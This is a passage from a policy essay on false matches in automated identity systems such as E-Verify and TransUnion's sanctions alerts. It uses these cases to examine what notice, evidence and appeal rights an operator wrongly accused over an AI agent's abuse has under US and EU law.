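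Both estimates depend on assumptions. Hahn (2025) says in *Statement of Jessie Hahn* that the 2012 model assumes 70% of workers were properly told about their mismatch. Hahn, whose organisation opposes expanding E-Verify, adds that no outside evaluation has measured the system's error rates since then, although they have probably fallen.

The errors were much more common for some groups. These are the shares of authorised workers whom E-Verify flagged in 2009 and later cleared:

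| Group | Flagged, then cleared |
|---|---|
| US citizens | 0.2% |
| Permanent residents | 0.7% |
| Other authorised noncitizens | 4.2% |

The true rates must be higher, because the table leaves out everyone who never corrected the error. Hahn reports that in spring 2008 the rate was 3.2% for naturalised citizens and 0.1% for citizens born in the country. Outdated citizenship records explain much of the difference, as they did for SAVE.

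USCIS does not count a mismatch as an error if the records actually differed. That fairly describes what the software did, but the worker still has to correct the records. Hahn cites figures showing that more than a third of contested cases in 2012 took longer than eight working days. Westat found that immigration authorities charged $330 to $460 to record a name change and issue new documents, and it recommended dropping fees for people correcting their records.

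### Notice, review and a second check

Westat's estimates suggest that telling people about a wrong match is one of the most effective ways to correct it. If employers had told every authorised worker about the mismatch and how to contest it, almost 99% of final nonconfirmations would have been right instead of 94%, and roughly 80% of the wrong ones would have been prevented.

Review by government staff also helped. In cases handled by USCIS, 90% of final nonconfirmations were right, but only about 58% would have been without the review. The reviewers of face matches described earlier did much worse, but they had only the photographs. USCIS staff could search up to 12 databases, so they often had evidence that the automated check had not used.

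Social Security staff often failed to log that a worker had come in to correct a record. E-Verify checked the records again just before issuing a final result, and this resolved 60% of the about 7,700 successful contests at Social Security.

Such safeguards can fail. E-Verify (2025) warned that a technical fault affected cases referred to Social Security offices between 9 April and 5 May 2025. Some workers may have received a final nonconfirmation despite visiting an office to resolve the mismatch. AILA's *E‑Verify Alert Regarding Mismatch Case Issue* (2025) reproduces the advice to employers not to dismiss anyone because of those results.

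A worker who receives a wrong final result has no formal appeal, according to Hahn. The employer has little reason to question the result, since the law protects employers from liability when they rely on E-Verify in good faith. Government staff told Westat that some employers ran checks on workers they already suspected of fraud so that they could blame the dismissal on E-Verify. An AI company could similarly blame a vendor's match score for a suspension, unless the law holds the company responsible for its decision.

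### TransUnion and the list of suspected terrorists

Compensation can be hard to get even when the error is obvious. The credit agency TransUnion sold a service that warned businesses if a customer might be on a government sanctions list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, according to the American Law Institute's *US Supreme Court Cites Torts Restatement*. Sergio Ramirez found out that the service had flagged him when a car dealer refused to sell him a car.

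Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained such an alert. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to $40 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). The U.S. Supreme Court then overturned the award by five votes to four in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021).

The majority held that only people who have suffered concrete harm can sue for damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 people to other businesses, which the court considered similar to defamation. The reports said only "potential match", which was literally true, but this made no difference. The alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files, and the majority compared this to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a drawer. The risk that TransUnion would send those alerts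 out later was not enough for damages, although an imminent and substantial risk can justify a court order to prevent the harm.

The group also complained about the format of letters TransUnion sent them. SCOTUSblog reports that this claim failed for everyone except Ramirez because nobody else had shown that they opened the letters. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, thought it common sense that a letter linking someone to terrorism or drug trafficking is harmful.

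The ruling suggests how American courts might treat a log search that returns 230 customers. If the list stays inside the AI company, the 229 innocent customers may have no claim for damages in federal court. If the company sends all 230 names to other platforms as "possible scammers", those 229 have a much stronger claim. Sharing an unchecked list therefore creates legal risk for the company as well as harm to its customers.

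### Which laws protect a wrongly named operator?

The Fair Credit Reporting Act required TransUnion to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", as quoted in Impact Fund's *SCOTUS Rules on TransUnion v. Ramirez Class Action*. The Act also requires credit agencies to investigate disputes, usually within 30 days, and to delete information they cannot verify. In E-Verify, by contrast, an unanswered mismatch counts against the worker.

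In a 2021 opinion, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned consumer reporting agencies against reporting information matched on names alone. Hudson Cook's *Regulatory Reversal* reports that the Bureau withdrew the opinion in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The Fair Credit Reporting Act continues to require agencies to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, and NCLC (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. But the Act covers reports on individuals for purposes such as credit, insurance and employment, so it would apply to a register of AI agents only if someone supplied the register's entries for such decisions.

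The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who holds personal data to keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to correct mistakes without delay. A person wrongly named as an agent's operator could request the data, have it corrected, and have its use restricted while the holder checks whether it is accurate. The holder normally has a month to respond and must generally pass any correction on to those who received the data.

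The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. When it allows such a decision under a contract or with consent, the person can demand human review and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The same reasoning might apply to an AI company whose match scores other platforms follow. Only people have these rights, so an operator that is a company would generally need other legal grounds to contest a match.

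The EU's Digital Services Act protects companies too. A service that hosts users' content must explain why it has removed something or suspended an account for breaking the law or its terms, including the facts it relied on and whether it used automated tools. Larger platforms must also let users complain for free for at least six months, and may not rely on automation alone to decide complaints. If the complaint fails, the user can go to a certified dispute settlement body, though its decisions are not binding.

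The duty to give reasons does not cover deceptive commercial content sent in high volumes, so a company wrongly matched to a spam campaign might get no explanation. It is unclear whether a company that only provides access to an AI model counts as a hosting service. If it does not, an operator could have stronger rights against the social network that blocked its agent than against the vendor that closed its account.

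The AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, offers a partial appeal. If a large platform refuses an agent for failing its privacy or security standards, it must give the provider its reasons and 14 days to fix the problem, though the agent may stay locked out while the provider fixes it. The provider can appeal to the FTC, which can restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported.

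The draft sets out no such procedure when a platform blocks an agent for repeatedly facilitating fraud or malicious activity. This is the accusation a wrongly matched operator is most likely to face. The operator could still file a general complaint that the platform had broken the law, but the draft doesn't guarantee notice or a deadline for an answer. It also leaves the FTC to decide how to remove a provider from the register. Extending the existing right of appeal to accusations of fraud would close much of this gap.

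### What an accused operator needs to see

An accusation that gives only the result, such as "your account was linked to abuse", is almost impossible to answer. The operator needs to know which action the accuser means and exactly when it happened, so it can check whether its agents were doing something else at the time.

Suppose the evidence makes a match 95% likely, or odds of 19 to 1. The operator produces records showing that its agent was busy elsewhere. If an innocent operator could produce such records 90% of the time and a guilty one could fake them 10% of the time, the odds fall to

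19 × (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 2.1 to 1,

or 68%. That is well below the 95% threshold for a suspension. Without the time of the incident, the operator could not have found the right records.

The operator also needs to see which details the investigators compared, including any that did not match, because an investigator who has already settled on a suspect may leave those out. A match on network address and writing style is much weaker evidence if both are typical of a reseller's customers.

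An error rate means little unless the operator also knows how many candidates the search covered. In the earlier log search, a false match rate of 0.23% still produced about 230 false candidates. The accuser should tell the operator the number of comparisons, the threshold, and the share of past matches at that threshold that were wrong. If nobody has measured that share, the accuser should say so.

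Much of the evidence that could clear an operator is in other companies' logs. A customer whose key was stolen needs the vendor's record of where each login came from, and perhaps the victim's record of what the agent did. If a vendor deletes its logs after 30 days, they will be gone for most of the six months in which EU users can complain to a platform. Vendors could solve this by preserving the relevant entries as soon as they open a case and keeping them until the appeal period ends.

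The operator can't have the whole log because it contains other customers' private sessions. An independent examiner could look at the other candidates and report whether any of them fits the evidence better.

### Does disclosure help offenders?

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some of this secret. In tests by Chocron and colleagues, operators who knew the list of possible signals could evade most searches of conversations but few searches of web pages.

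The cost rule can show when disclosure is worth this loss. Suppose a company suspends 1,000 accounts, 50 of them wrongly, and disclosing the evidence raises the number of successful appeals from 10 to 40. If one wrongful suspension counts as much as 20 misses, and a successful appeal fully undoes the harm, the 30 extra corrections are worth as much as preventing 600 misses. If the company published its full list of signals and its searches lost as much recovery as in those tests, it would miss about 730 of the 950 offenders when searching conversations, but only about 23 when searching web pages. Full disclosure would therefore be worthwhile for web pages but not for conversations.

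A company rarely has to publish the whole list, though. It could show the accused only the signals used in that case, since the next search will draw different ones. This works less well if offenders share what they learn. If each search drew five signals at random from a list of 28, ten cases would reveal about 86% of the list on average. The company would have to keep adding signals or show them only to an independent examiner.

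EU law already has a procedure for cases where explaining a decision could reveal confidential details. In a 2025 case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, the Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of how the system used their data. A company that considers the details a trade secret must give them to the court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. A similar rule would let someone test the evidence against an operator without revealing to scammers which signals are used for matching.

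Most of what an operator needs, such as the time of the incident, the number of accounts searched and the measured error rate, would do little to help an offender avoid the next search. Offenders may also have easier ways to avoid detection. Westat's 2009 evaluation estimated that about half of unauthorised workers got through E-Verify by using someone else's identity or other fraud. This worked because, as Migration Policy Institute's *Employment Verification* explains, the system can confirm that a document is genuine but not that it belongs to the person presenting it. Keeping the reasons for a mismatch secret would not have stopped these workers, but it would have made it harder for authorised workers to correct their records.
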